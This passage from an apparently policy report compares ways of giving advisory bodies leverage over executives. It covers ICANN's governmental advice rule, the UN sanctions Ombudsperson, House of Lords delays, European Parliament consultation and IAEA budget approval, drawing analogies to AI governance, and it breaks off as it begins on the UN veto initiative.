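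The compromise also limited what the GAC could do after the board had accepted its advice. The 2016 reforms created the Empowered Community, through which ICANN's constituent groups jointly exercise powers such as rejecting a budget or removing directors. The GAC may take part in the Community's decisions, but it can only advise when other groups challenge the board's implementation of GAC consensus advice. Otherwise governments could supply the advice and then help to block a challenge to it.

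Some dissenters on the working group thought the package discriminated against the GAC. Others thought a committee with such privileged advisory status should have no decision-making role in the Empowered Community.

### Overriding governments: .xxx

The best-known refusal of GAC advice predates the 60% rule. In 2007, ICANN rejected an application from the company ICM Registry to run .xxx as a domain for adult websites. ICM took the case to independent review, in which an outside panel decides whether the board has complied with ICANN's articles and bylaws. According to BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one*, the panel found that the board had been seriously inconsistent in reversing its earlier view that the application qualified. The board reopened the matter in 2010.

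The GAC wrote in March 2011 that some members emphatically opposed the domain and that others neither endorsed nor opposed it. The board had concluded in December that approval would conflict with three items of GAC advice. It set out its position in writing, met the GAC in Brussels and talked to it again in San Francisco. On 18 March 2011 the board declared that no mutually acceptable solution existed, approved the agreement and gave its reasons. Nine directors voted in favour, three voted against and four abstained.

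Nine votes out of sixteen are 56%, so under today's threshold the board would have fallen one vote short of rejecting consensus advice. The rule might not have applied, although under ICANN's current definition, members who neither support nor oppose advice do not prevent a consensus. BTW Media rightly warns against treating the vote as a direct test, and one of the four who abstained might have voted in favour if the outcome had depended on it. But the example shows that a single extra vote can matter on a divided board.

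### When the board deferred too readily

ICANN's next major expansion of top-level domains began in 2012. Under the guidebook for applicants, a consensus objection from the GAC created a strong presumption that the board should refuse an application. The board accepted such advice on .gcc, .thai, .amazon and .africa, though for .africa it refused DCA's application but not a rival one. An acceptance rate would count all four as successes for the GAC, even though independent reviews later went against two of the decisions.

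DCA won its case in 2015. The GAC had given no reasons for its advice and the board had not asked for any, which the panel held was inconsistent with ICANN's articles and bylaws. But the review did not change who got the domain. ICANN resumed its evaluation of DCA's application, which failed at a later stage. In 2017 it put .africa into operation under the rival applicant, which had the African Union's support.

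The dispute over .amazon lasted much longer. The online retailer Amazon applied in 2012 for the domain and its Chinese and Japanese versions. Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region and a river that they share with their neighbours. Amazon replied that no law gave those countries a right to block its application.

The GAC did not object by consensus at first. In July 2013, the United States announced that it would remain neutral on this and several other contested names. Neutrality is not a formal objection, so the GAC could advise by consensus that the applications should not proceed. The board accepted the advice in May 2014.

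Amazon sought independent review and won in 2017. A majority of the panel recommended that the board promptly reconsider the applications and judge for itself whether sound public policy reasons justified refusing them. In BTW Media's reading, the board erred by deferring to the GAC without judging the merits itself. In October 2017 the board asked the GAC for more information about the merits of its advice. The GAC replied in March 2018 that it had nothing to add beyond its latest communiqué, the statement it issues after each meeting.

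The board then tried to broker an agreement between Amazon and the eight countries of the region. In May 2019 it found the company's proposed commitments acceptable and let the applications continue. The following month the GAC asked the board to explain in writing "whether and why" it thought this decision complied with GAC advice, because the eight countries felt their concerns had not been addressed. The board's response, ICANN's *GAC Advice* (2019), classified the question as follow-up to earlier advice and noted that the GAC had issued no new consensus advice. ICANN put .amazon into operation in 2020.

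Governments thus delayed Amazon for about seven years and won some commitments from it, but Amazon still got the name. Their influence was far smaller than the board's acceptance of their advice in 2014 would suggest. The case also shows how an executive body can avoid the 60% rule even when acting in good faith. If it believes its decision satisfies the advice, it does not treat the decision as a rejection and so does not need the extra votes.

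In the cost model, independent review by a court or panel raises the expected cost of refusing advice, p × L, but the African and Amazon cases added a similar cost to accepting it. The 2016 reforms confirmed that a harmed party may challenge a decision that breaches the bylaws even if the board acted on GAC advice. They also required every advisory committee to give a rationale, and left the board to judge whether the rationale is adequate. This favors governments that are willing to publish their reasons over those that would prefer to object without explanation.

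### How to avoid the vote

The 60% rule applies only when the board rejects advice, and the board can often avoid doing so. CCWG-Accountability stated that its recommendation created no new obligation for the board to "consider, vote upon, or to implement" GAC advice. A board that lacks the ten votes needed to reject advice, or wants to avoid a public argument with governments, can leave the advice pending.

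A 2019 inventory listed 192 items of consensus advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) to ICANN's board. The board had neither accepted nor rejected 18 of them, about 9%. ICANN's *Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) Advice Status* (2024) showed 38 open items of consensus advice as of March 2024. ICANN had done no more than acknowledge seven, was still evaluating 12 and was implementing 16, while three awaited closure. One of the items under evaluation dated from October 2014.

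That item concerned the names and acronyms of intergovernmental organisations, and it is a poor example of evasion. While ICANN's policy groups spent years working out how these organisations could contest the misuse of their names, the board kept a temporary ban on registering domain names that matched the reserved acronyms. The organisations might have lost that protection if the board had quickly rejected the advice.

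Whether deferral hurts the advisers therefore depends on what they asked for. By doing nothing, the board complies for the time being with a GAC request not to approve a domain, but in effect refuses a request for a new programme. If governments advise an AI safety body to test models in more languages, and the body is "still considering" this three years later, it has in effect rejected the advice without voting against it, negotiating or giving a final statement of reasons.

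Some deferral is legitimate. Advice often asks for a result without saying how to achieve it, and the board may need to wait for other groups to finish their work. In September 2023, for example, the board deferred action on advice about reaching applicants in underserved regions until it had decided on related recommendations. But outsiders can't tell whether the board needs more time or is reluctant to answer.

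The GAC had this problem when it tried to measure its influence. It asked its independent secretariat to examine what had happened to its advice between 2012 and early 2015. In a letter to the board's chair, the GAC (2016) reported that it was sometimes hard to tell whether the board had accepted a piece of advice, how far ICANN had implemented it, and whether the result was what the GAC had intended.

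The review also found that ICANN was less likely to implement advice exactly as requested when the advice imposed rules, checks or restrictions on somebody else. Advice that was less contentious and affected other parties less was more likely to be implemented as requested. This is another reason to distrust acceptance rates. The review predates the 60% rule, so it can't show whether the threshold has changed this pattern.

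### A rejection under the new rule

The clearest rejection since 2016 came in January 2025, after a dispute over how ICANN should choose between rival applicants for the same domain. In the 2012 round, applicants could settle such contests privately, including through auctions in which the losers shared the money. If they reached no agreement, ICANN held its own auction. Governments worried about non-commercial applicants because auctions favour rich ones.

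In June 2023 the GAC advised the board by consensus to avoid auctions of last resort between commercial and non-commercial applicants, and suggested that ICANN might explore alternatives such as drawing lots. The board deferred its answer, then in June 2024 gave formal notice that it might act against the advice. It said that sorting applicants into the two classes would be hard, that drawing lots might face legal restrictions, and that the policy it had already adopted retained the auctions.

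The GAC responded within days. GAC's *Auctions* (2024) asked the board to ban private auctions and to hold an urgent community-wide discussion before it acted against the earlier advice. After that discussion, ICANN (2024) announced the board's decision in September:

| What the GAC wanted | What the board decided |
|---|---|
| No private auctions | No private settlements of any kind |
| Better chances for applicants with little money | Applicants may name alternatives and switch to one if somebody else wants their first choice |
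| No last-resort auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants | Last-resort auctions stay |
| Consider drawing lots | No raffle |

The board and the GAC accepted the alternative names as a mutually acceptable solution. In January 2025 the board formally rejected the 2023 advice "as originally presented" and adopted the alternative names.

The board's design changed in the direction governments wanted, although the outcome would be counted as a defeat for the GAC in a tally of accepted and rejected advice. Governments can't claim all the credit, because the board had questioned private settlements as early as 2020, and the committee that represents ordinary internet users had also given advice on how to resolve these contests. The alternative names are better evidence of the GAC's influence, because they came out of a discussion it had demanded.

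The episode also suggests that the duty to negotiate mattered more than the threshold. The GAC gained about seven months between the board's notice and its final vote, and used them to propose other options. It would have had that opportunity whether the final vote required nine directors or ten.

Other negotiations have been shorter or much longer. In July 2024, ICANN (2024) notified the GAC of another possible departure from its advice, on financial help for applicants. The GAC wanted ICANN to choose recipients at the end of a twelve-month window instead of first come, first served, so that late applicants from underserved regions would not lose out. ICANN (2024) scheduled a consultation call for 16 September. A month later the GAC confirmed a compromise, and the board adopted its response on 24 October (ICANN, *Board Activities and Meetings*, 2024). By contrast, the GAC (2022) still listed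 a consultation on the names of intergovernmental organisations as open in September 2022, nearly two years after the board resolution that prompted it.

The 2026 round of applications will test the rule on individual domains. The group that designed the round's policy recommended dropping the guidebook's strong presumption in favour of GAC objections, a presumption that had no basis in the bylaws. According to the Goldstein Report, a trade newsletter, the board adopted the new guidebook in late 2025. Governments have continued to press their concerns. ICANN's *GAC Communique Drafting (3 of 6)* (2026), a transcript from March, shows the committee drafting text on financial support, community applications and the application system. Advice against a particular applicant will be a harder test than advice about procedure, because the applicant has money at stake and can go to independent review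 if the board simply defers to governments.

### Making inaction count as consent: the UN Ombudsperson

Reverse consensus avoids ICANN's problem of deferral, because the advice takes effect if the executive does nothing. The Security Council uses a version of it for its list of people and groups associated with al-Qaida and ISIL. Every state must freeze their assets, and the people listed may not travel abroad.

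A committee of all fifteen Council members manages the list by consensus. For years, any one member could therefore keep a name on it, and listed people had no independent body to complain to. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had had no effective chance to contest the case against him. After the ruling, states that obeyed the Council risked losing in their own courts.

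The Council created the office of Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, and removal still needed all fifteen members. Resolution 1989 of June 2011 reversed the default. Since then the procedure has run as follows:

1. A listed person or group petitions the Ombudsperson, who gathers information from governments and talks to the petitioner.
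2. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation.
3. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it.
4. If they don't all agree, any member can have the question referred to the Security Council within the 60 days. The sanctions remain in force until the Council decides.

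If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list.

By the early 2020s, the office had taken on roughly a hundred cases, and most of the completed ones had ended in removal. Neither the committee nor the Council had overturned any recommendation to remove a name.

The default can't fully explain that striking record. The first Ombudsperson took office only in mid-2010, so there was little experience under the old rule for comparison. European courts were also pressing governments to treat listed people more fairly. An Ombudsperson might avoid recommendations that powerful members would fight, and members might give way because the petitioners no longer mattered much to them. Still, the record shows that an executive made up of states, including all five permanent members of the Council, can accept a rule under which somebody else's advice takes effect if the executive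 does nothing.

The two systems differ in more than the number of votes:

| | ICANN and the GAC | The sanctions committee and the Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Governments, with none formally objecting | One independent official |
| Subject | Any public policy question about domain names | Whether one name stays on a list |
| Votes needed to reject | 10 of 16 | 15 of 15, unless a member refers the case to the Council |
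| Time limit | None | 60 days |
| If the executive does nothing | The advice stays pending | The advice takes effect |

ICANN could not simply copy the second column, because some advice requires further decisions before it can take effect. Officials can act on "Remove this name" directly, but somebody must design the steps before they can act on "Take steps to avoid auctions." Reverse consensus suits advice that has a yes-or-no answer or is specific enough for officials to carry out as written. For broader advice, a default could at most force a vote by a certain date, or stop the executive from proceeding until it has held one.

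Reverse consensus also leaves the executive other ways to resist. The most obvious is referral to the Security Council, where a decision to keep or lift sanctions would need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Since the sanctions continue until the Council decides, a permanent member could in principle refer a case and then veto lifting them. The process also depends on someone holding the office, which was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, leaving nobody to make new recommendations.

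The World Trade Organization has fared worse. Its members adopt a dispute panel's ruling unless every member objects, including the winner, so the losing state can't block it directly. But appointments to the Appellate Body need consensus, which lets a single member block them. The United States did so, and by December 2019 the body could no longer hear appeals. Since then, losing states have been able to keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no members. A strong default therefore has to cover appointments and appeals too, or opponents will use those instead.

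### A veto in disguise?

The GAC rule lets the board act without governments' consent, so it is not legally a veto, though critics say it amounts to one. Ten directors can refuse the advice, and the bylaws set out what the board must do if negotiations fail.

BTW Media argues that rejecting governments' advice can be so burdensome that the board rarely tries. Before they vote, directors must prepare a case, hold a coalition together and spend months in talks. Governments whose advice is rejected can regulate domain companies at home, or argue that states should run the naming system. Staff may therefore drop an option as soon as they learn that governments dislike it, and no record of rejected advice would show this.

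The rule is meant to create some of this pressure. If governments' advice could be refused without consequence, they would have only the kind of consultation that Arnstein called tokenism. Much of the rest of the pressure comes from governments' regulators and diplomats, which they would still have if a simple majority could reject their advice. On a full board, the threshold requires only one more vote than a simple majority. Abolishing it would therefore do little to protect a body from governments.

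The objection is stronger when the executive accepts advice without judging it for itself, as ICANN's board did over .africa and .amazon. Other people are then harmed by a decision that the executive has not justified. Independent review is a better remedy than a lower threshold for rejecting advice, because it makes the board examine advice before it accepts or rejects it.

A single government that formally objects has the closest thing to a veto in the GAC. It can't stop the board from acting, but it can deprive every other government of the stronger protection. A coalition of small states might find this more frustrating than the 60% threshold, particularly if the objecting state has large domain companies.

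The Ombudsperson's rule comes closer to transferring power. If fourteen members of the committee want to keep a name on the list and the fifteenth disagrees, the name is removed unless one of the fourteen refers the case to the Council. This rule is easier to defend for sanctions than for many other decisions, because a person wrongly kept on the list suffers for as long as the executive delays, and the committee can list someone again if removal was a mistake. The release of a dangerous AI model's weights could not be reversed in that way, so the executive's silence would be a poor reason to permit it.

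## Suspensive vetoes and the power to delay

A rejection threshold makes it harder for an executive to gather enough votes, while a suspensive veto delays what the executive already has the votes to do. The executive can eventually carry out its plan, but it may prefer to change the plan and act sooner.

### What a delay is worth

In the cost-of-refusal model, each month of delay caused a fixed loss. In practice, the loss depends on the executive's timetable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government values a new law at 100 units and an upper house can delay it for 13 months.

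| The government's situation | Cost of a 13-month delay |
|---|---|
| It can wait: each month without the law costs 0.2 units | 2.6 |
| It is in a hurry: each month costs 2 units | 26 |
| It expects to lose an election in nine months, and its successor would drop the law | 100 |

The government will amend the law if it prefers the amendments to the delay. The upper house has the same legal power in all three cases, but it can win only trivial changes in the first and could ask for almost anything in the last.

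These figures are upper limits. If the upper house also wants the law, waiting hurts it too, and the government may doubt its threat to delay. An upper house that would be content with no law can hold out more easily. Delay therefore helps people who oppose a decision more than people who want a better version of it.

Delay can also change a decision without any bargain. It gives critics time to find evidence and allies, and members of the executive time to change their minds.

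### The House of Lords and the Parliament Acts

The United Kingdom's Parliament has an elected House of Commons, where the government normally has a majority, and a House of Lords whose members are mostly appointed. The Lords could once veto any bill. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, the dispute over this power peaked when the Lords blocked the "People's Budget" of 1909. The Parliament Act 1911 replaced the veto with a power to delay most bills over three parliamentary sessions, which usually last about a year each. The Parliament Act 1949 reduced the three sessions to two.

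England and Fox (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, set out the procedure as it now stands:

1. The Commons passes a bill and sends it to the Lords at least one month before the end of the session.
2. The Lords reject it. They can do this by voting it down, by insisting on amendments that the Commons will not accept, or by failing to finish with it before the session ends.
3. The Commons passes an identical bill in the next session. At least a year must separate the bill's second reading in the first session, when MPs vote on its general principle, from its final passage through the Commons in the second.
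4. The Lords receive this bill at least one month before the second session ends, and reject it again.
5. The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, certifies that the bill has met the conditions. It then becomes law with the monarch's assent, unless the Commons decides otherwise.

The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) puts the minimum delay at 13 months in practice.

The two bills must be identical, apart from updates needed because of the passage of time and changes the Lords made. This stops the Commons from imposing a text the Lords never had a chance to consider, but it also makes compromise awkward. The Commons may send a list of suggested amendments with the second bill, and can adopt any that the Lords accept, even if the Lords reject the bill as a whole. England and Fox found that the Commons had formally proposed such amendments only twice, and that the Lords had never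 accepted one.

The limit is much shorter for money bills, which deal only with matters such as taxation and public spending. If the Lords do not pass one unamended within a month, it can become law without them. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), a guide for the lawyers who draft government bills, notes that no bill has ever become law in this way. Presumably the Lords have had little reason to hold up a money bill when they could delay it by only a month.

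The Lords still have a full veto on some matters. The override does not apply to a bill that would extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, or to bills that start in the Lords. Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber*, put bills that start in the Lords at roughly a third of the total. The Lords can also reject secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act.

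### Four laws without the Lords' consent

Since 1949 the Commons has used the procedure four times:

- The War Crimes Act 1991 allowed British courts to try people for war crimes committed in German-held territory during the Second World War.
- The European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 introduced an electoral system in which people voted for a party's list and could not choose between its candidates.
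- The Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 lowered the age of consent for sex between men to match the age for heterosexual couples.
- The Hunting Act 2004 banned hunting with dogs in England and Wales.

The Commons used the 1911 procedure to pass the 1949 Act without the Lords' consent, and the 1949 Act made it easier to override the Lords. Supporters of hunting challenged this in 2005, in *Jackson v Attorney General*, and lost, although most of the judges thought the Commons could not use the procedure to remove the protection against prolonging a parliament. Anyone who designs a power of delay has to consider whether the executive can use the override procedure to shorten the delay.

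Four uses in more than seventy years are a poor measure of the Acts' effect, because the two sides usually settle or one gives up before the Acts are used. In the 1970s the Lords agreed to two bills in their second session, one on trade unions and one on the nationalisation of the aircraft and shipbuilding industries. The Hansard Society thinks the Lords often back down in the first session because they know the Commons can override them, but says nobody can accurately estimate how often this happens.

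A temporary delay can also become permanent if the executive decides that a second attempt isn't worth the trouble. In March 2007 the Lords voted down a bill to allow some fraud trials without a jury. The Attorney General had said during the debate that the government would bring the bill back in the next session, but the government never did.

### How often governments give way

The best figures on government defeats in the House of Lords come from Meg Russell, a political scientist at University College London. The Lords defeats the government by voting for something ministers oppose, usually an amendment to a bill. The Commons can reverse the change, and the bill then goes back and forth until the two houses agree or the session ends.

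Russell reports that after 274 government defeats in the House of Lords between 1999 and 2006, the government wholly or substantially accepted what the Lords wanted in 110 cases (40%). It made very minor concessions in 17% and rejected the Lords' position outright in 42%. The Lords were more likely to win on major policies than on minor ones. Russell and Sciara's *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (2008), the study behind these figures, found that the size of the majority against the government was not a significant factor.

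The 13-month delay can't explain all of these concessions. Ministers may give way on a small point to save a few days, or because the Lords have found a mistake. On larger issues, they may be unsure that their own MPs will support them. The Commons voted down the government's attempt to reverse a Lords amendment on religious hatred. In 2008 ministers dropped a plan to hold terrorist suspects for up to 42 days without charge, which the Commons had passed by only nine votes. PSA Parliaments (2018), a blog by specialists in legislatures, observes that governments can easily overturn Lords defeats when their own MPs firmly support them, but may have to change policy when that support is uncertain. By then the Lords had defeated the government 14 times on its bill to leave the European Union, and some Conservative peers had rebelled every time.

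Delay therefore seems to be most effective against a divided executive. The Lords make the government hold another vote, which it might lose. This is useful in an adviser, since a united executive loses only time by voting again. The pattern also suggests that consulted states would gain from having allies on the executive board.

The 40% may overstate the effect of defeats. Since 1997, ministers have had to prepare a written strategy for handling the Lords before they introduce a bill. Russell found that this may include keeping concessions in reserve for the Lords, and sometimes refusing them when MPs raise the same points earlier. A concession that ministers had already decided to make counts as a success for the Lords, although the defeat didn't cause it. But the strategy also makes ministers think about objections before they publish a bill, and a count of defeats misses any changes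 they make then. More than half of the peers Russell surveyed in 2007 thought it very important that governments amended their own bills under pressure from peers, while only a third said the same of defeats.

Russell's history also shows that a power of delay depends on the willingness to use it. In 1999 Parliament removed most of the peers who had inherited their seats. The legal powers of the Lords stayed the same, but three quarters of peers later said the reform had made their house more legitimate. The Lords insisted on amendments that the Commons had rejected on four bills between 1974 and 1979, when a Labour government had a small majority or none, and on 17 bills between 2001 and 2005. Russell notes that the size of the government's majority and the kind of bills it proposed may also have contributed to the increase.

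She expected government defeats to remain frequent if the Conservatives returned to power, because Labour and the Liberal Democrats could combine against them. UK Parliament's *Government defeats in the House of Lords* (2024) allows a rough check. Defeats fell to 11 in the 2014–15 session, when the Conservatives governed with the Liberal Democrats, but reached 128 in 2021–22, when the Conservatives governed alone. Sessions vary in length, but the contrast fits her view that party numbers matter a great deal.

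### Governments in a hurry

In 2005 the British government's power to detain foreign terrorist suspects without trial was about to expire, and ministers needed a new law to replace it. The Lords defeated the government 18 times on the bill and insisted on their amendments four times, and the dispute ended with a 32-hour sitting. Ministers refused to put an expiry date in the bill, but promised that Parliament could revisit the law the following year. The Lords could delay the bill by only a few days, but that mattered because the deadline was so close.

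The Employment Rights Bill is a more recent example. Labour had promised to protect workers against unfair dismissal from their first day in a job. The Lords voted against this, and did so again on 17 November 2025, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Lords (2025)*. Later that month ministers accepted a six-month qualifying period. They wanted other parts of the bill to take effect in April 2026, and further rounds between the two houses would have endangered that date. The Conservative leader in the Lords, writing in PoliticsHome, credits the concession to a campaign by peers, but unions and business groups had also negotiated over the compromise.

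The Safety of Rwanda Bill, which allowed the government to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, is evidence against a simple version of the bargaining argument. In March 2024 the Hansard Society pointed out that Parliament had only nine months left before it had to dissolve for an election, so the government had no time to override the Lords (the third row of the table above). The Lords could have blocked the bill until the election, and they repeatedly defeated the government on it, but they gave way in April. The bill became law that month (Ridley-Castle 2024, *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?*). Labour won the election in July and scrapped the scheme.

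The Lords had the power to stop the policy but were unwilling to use it against an elected house that kept insisting on it. A committee of governments might be less reluctant than appointed peers, since its members would represent the people affected. But small states that depend on a capability-holder for aid or access to technology might still back down.

### The European Parliament: how a right to be heard became a power to delay

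The European Parliament gained its power to delay under the consultation procedure from a court case about sweeteners, although nobody had set out to give it that power.

According to the *Isoglucose case* entry in the Penguin Companion to European Union, the European Commission proposed new rules in March 1979 for the market in isoglucose, a sugar made from cereals. The Council asked the Parliament for an urgent opinion because the rules were due to apply from July. In May the Parliament sent the proposal back to one of its committees, then ended its session for the first direct European elections. In June the Council adopted the rules without waiting for the opinion.

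Roquette Frères, a French producer, challenged the regulation, and the European Court of Justice annulled it in October 1980 in *Roquette Frères v Council* (Case 138/79). The court held that consultation was essential to the procedure because it let the people of Europe take part in lawmaking through an assembly. The Council had to receive the Parliament's opinion, or at least use every means of getting it, and it had not asked the Parliament to hold an extra session. *45 Years Since Roquette Frères v Council (C-138/79)* (Vigano, 2025) calls the case a milestone in the balance between the EU's institutions.

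The judgment gave the Parliament no say over the content of the law. In 1981 the Council consulted the Parliament properly and reimposed the isoglucose quotas retroactively, which the court later upheld. The producers therefore gained very little, but the Parliament gained much more because the Council now had to wait for its opinion on every proposal under the procedure.

The Parliament soon changed its own rules to make use of this. It can now vote on the amendments it wants, then postpone the final vote that completes its opinion while it asks whether the Commission will accept the amendments. If the Commission refuses, the Parliament can send the proposal back to committee, and the Council has to keep waiting for the opinion.

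The Council could still have evaded the duty to consult by obtaining an opinion on one text and adopting another. The European Court of Justice ruled this out in Case C-65/90, which concerned a regulation on foreign hauliers. After consulting the Parliament, the Council had made substantial changes that the Parliament had not asked for. The court annulled the regulation because the Council had not consulted the Parliament again.

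### The limit: Case C-65/93

The court set a limit on the Parliament's power in 1995, in *Parliament v Council* (Case C-65/93). In October 1992 the Council asked for an urgent opinion on lower tariffs for goods from developing countries. The existing scheme was due to expire at the end of the year. The Parliament agreed to treat the matter as urgent and put it on the agenda for 18 December, but closed that day's sitting early without debating it. The Council adopted the regulation three days later.

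This time the Parliament lost. The court held that the institutions owe each other a duty of sincere cooperation, and that the Parliament had breached it by closing the sitting for reasons unrelated to the proposal, even though it knew about the deadline. The Parliament therefore could not complain that the Council had acted without its opinion.

Under the two judgments, the Parliament may take time to examine a proposal and press for amendments, but it can't withhold its opinion forever. The court did not say how many months would be too many. The treaties are more precise in a few areas. For some international agreements, the Council may set a deadline based on the urgency of the matter, and may act without an opinion if the Parliament misses it.

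### When delay worked in Brussels

Kardasheva examined every completed proposal. A study of only the famous disputes would have exaggerated the Parliament's influence, since people remember the cases in which it resisted. The conditions she found for the Parliament's influence help to explain how delay works.

One condition was the Commission's support, partly because of the voting rules. The Commission can change its own proposal at any time before the Council acts. The Council usually needs unanimity to change the proposal against the Commission's wishes, even when it could adopt it by a qualified majority. So once the Parliament persuades the Commission to adopt an amendment, governments usually have to agree unanimously to remove it. If the Commission refuses, the amendment depends entirely on governments that may want the proposal unchanged.

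Another condition was whether the Parliament could link its opinion to other proposals on which it shared the final decision. An institution with a binding vote on some proposals can offer to cooperate on one law in return for changes to another. A purely advisory body has no such vote to trade, so it should expect less influence from the same right to delay.

The Parliament may also be more patient than the Council. A different government chairs the Council every six months and usually wants to finish as much as it can during its term. The Parliament sits for five years, and voters are more likely to blame their national government than the Parliament if a European law is late.

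Diego Varela offers a rival explanation. In his computer model, lobbyists offer policy ideas to lawmakers, but the Commission has time to listen to only some lobbyists. Consulting the Parliament lets the others reach the Commission indirectly, so the Parliament gains influence by bringing in new options. On this view, the right to be heard could matter even if the Parliament always answered on time.

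Both explanations predict that the Commission's attitude will matter. The link to other proposals fits the bargaining explanation better, since a good idea should not need other proposals to support it. Both explanations can be true, because the Parliament can use a delay to get the Commission's attention and a well-founded amendment to give it a reason to agree.

The procedure now covers much less than it did. The European Parliament lists taxation, competition and some social policy among the areas where it still applies. Tax proposals usually need the agreement of every government, which the Council can easily take years to reach, so delay by the Parliament may add little.

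### Sending a budget back: the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It is closer than the other two examples to the arrangement many people imagine for AI. All member states meet once a year in a General Conference, while a 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions.

Under Article V.E of the IAEA's Statute, the General Conference may approve the budget the Board recommends or return it with recommendations, in which case the Board must submit a new version. The Board needs the Conference's approval to adopt a budget, although the Conference cannot write one itself. Financial decisions in the Conference need a two-thirds majority, so slightly more than a third of the votes can block approval.

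This power is stronger than an ordinary suspensive veto because the Statute does not limit how often the Conference may return the budget and gives the Board no way to override it. But there is no well-known case of the Conference using the power. The Conference usually accepts what the Board recommends, as it did in the IAEA's *Regular Budget Appropriations for 2024* (2023).

States do most of the bargaining in the Board. In July 2003, after more than fifteen years without a significant increase, the Board agreed to add $15 million to a $245 million budget. According to the press release in the Acronym Institute's *Budget Breakthrough, Mounting Challenges* (2003), the Conference still had to approve the increase that September. The Board also reduces budgets. WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, reported that the Director General had asked the Board for a 2.8% increase for 2012,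 but the budget that reached the Conference contained a 2.1% increase.

The absence of returned budgets could mean that the power works, because the Board avoids proposals that a third of the members would reject, or that using it would do too much harm. The Conference meets in September and the financial year begins in January, so a returned budget might require a special session and would put the agency's work at risk. Many of the governments with the least influence on the Board also receive technical help from the agency, so returning a budget would delay their own projects.

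A power to send decisions back is easier to use when it can apply to part of a decision. The IAEA's Statute allows recommendations on parts of the budget, but the whole budget has to wait while the Board considers them. If a consulted body could return one chapter and let the rest proceed, it would harm itself less, and its threat to use the power would be more credible.

### How the designs compare

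| | House of Lords | European Parliament | IAEA General Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the clock | The Commons, when it first votes on the bill's principle | The Council, when it asks for an opinion | The Board, when it submits the budget |
| How long the delay lasts | At least 13 months, or one month for money bills | No fixed limit, but not forever | Until the Conference approves a budget |
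| How the executive overrides it | The Commons passes the same bill again in the next session | The Council acts once it has the opinion, whatever the opinion recommends | It cannot |
| What happens in an emergency | No exception; the Lords have to agree to move quickly | The Council can request an urgent opinion, and may go ahead if the Parliament fails to cooperate | No special rule for the budget |

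A fixed delay is predictable, but it lasts just as long when a decision is urgent. Britain manages without an emergency exception because the Lords usually cooperate. In April 2025, for example, both houses took a single day to pass a law to keep a steelworks open. An international body could not count on such cooperation among rival governments, and 13 months would be a very long time in AI development.

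A flexible delay suits urgent decisions better, but somebody has to judge whether the advisers are taking too long. In the EU, a court does this. Without one, the executive would probably decide for itself, and could declare an emergency whenever it wanted to stop waiting. One remedy is to set a short deadline for urgent matters and let the advisers extend it once by majority vote.

### Does delay reward obstruction?

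People who want no decision gain the most from delay, and a recent British bill shows how few of them it may take to prevent one. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have allowed adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live to ask for help to die. A backbench MP proposed it, the government stayed neutral, and the Commons passed it in 2025 by 23 votes.

The assisted dying bill ran out of time in the Lords and fell in April 2026 without a final vote there. LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying* reports that peers proposed more than 1,200 amendments, and that seven peers tabled or sponsored over 800 of them. Unlike the Commons, the Lords do not set time limits that force a debate to end. More than 100 peers later wrote to MPs that a small minority had used delaying tactics and undermined trust in the house's procedures.

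Supporters brought the bill back, hoping to use the Parliament Act if the Lords blocked it again, but the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, Boston 25 News, 2026).

Opponents of the bill can say that the delay worked as intended, because MPs reconsidered and changed their minds. Medical bodies had raised serious concerns about the safeguards, and the Commons majority had shrunk from 55 to 23 before the bill reached the Lords. Supporters can answer that the Commons had twice approved the bill, and that terminally ill people bore the consequences of the delay. Nobody can know whether MPs would have changed their minds without the delay.

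The result does not make the method better. A suspensive veto is easier to defend when the advisory body as a whole decides to use it. Here a few members used up the time, and the other peers never had to say whether they wanted to stop the bill. A rule that only a majority vote can start or extend a delay would have prevented this. It would also limit the power of a single government on a committee of nearly two hundred.

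The Parliament Acts contain some protection against endless debate. A bill that runs out of time counts as rejected, so the Lords can't avoid an override by refusing to vote. But this helps only a sponsor who can get the bill through the Commons again. England and Fox point out that a backbench MP does not control parliamentary time and may need the government's help. A government with a secure majority can outlast obstruction much more easily than a temporary coalition.

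Advisers may also delay one decision to win something on another. The European Parliament benefited from being able to link proposals in this way. Some will see this as ordinary politics, while others will object that it holds up a good proposal for unrelated reasons. The court's decision in C-65/93 discourages the most blatant cases. Requiring advisers to state what change they want before the delay period starts would discourage others, although a determined obstructor could ask for a change that the executive is certain to refuse.

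## Mandatory reports and debates: the UN veto initiative

Mandatory reporting lets an executive act at once but requires it to account for its actions to a wider body, whereas a power to delay makes it wait.

Most reporting duties carry no penalty. The executive must report in person or in writing, and the wider body may question and criticise it, but any sanction depends on politics. This falls short of accountability in Stewart's strict sense. Supporters still expect such duties to help, because an executive that knows it will have to defend a decision in public may choose a more defensible one, and the wider body may use the occasion to act on the problem itself.

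Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has held a debate after a veto in the Security Council, under a rule known as the veto initiative. The Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every state, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision by voting against it. The Assembly includes all 193 UN members and can discuss peace and security, but its powers are mostly limited to making recommendations.

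### Resolution 76/262 step by step

The rule comes from resolution 76/262, the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022). The procedure runs as follows:

1. One or more permanent members cast a veto in the Security Council.
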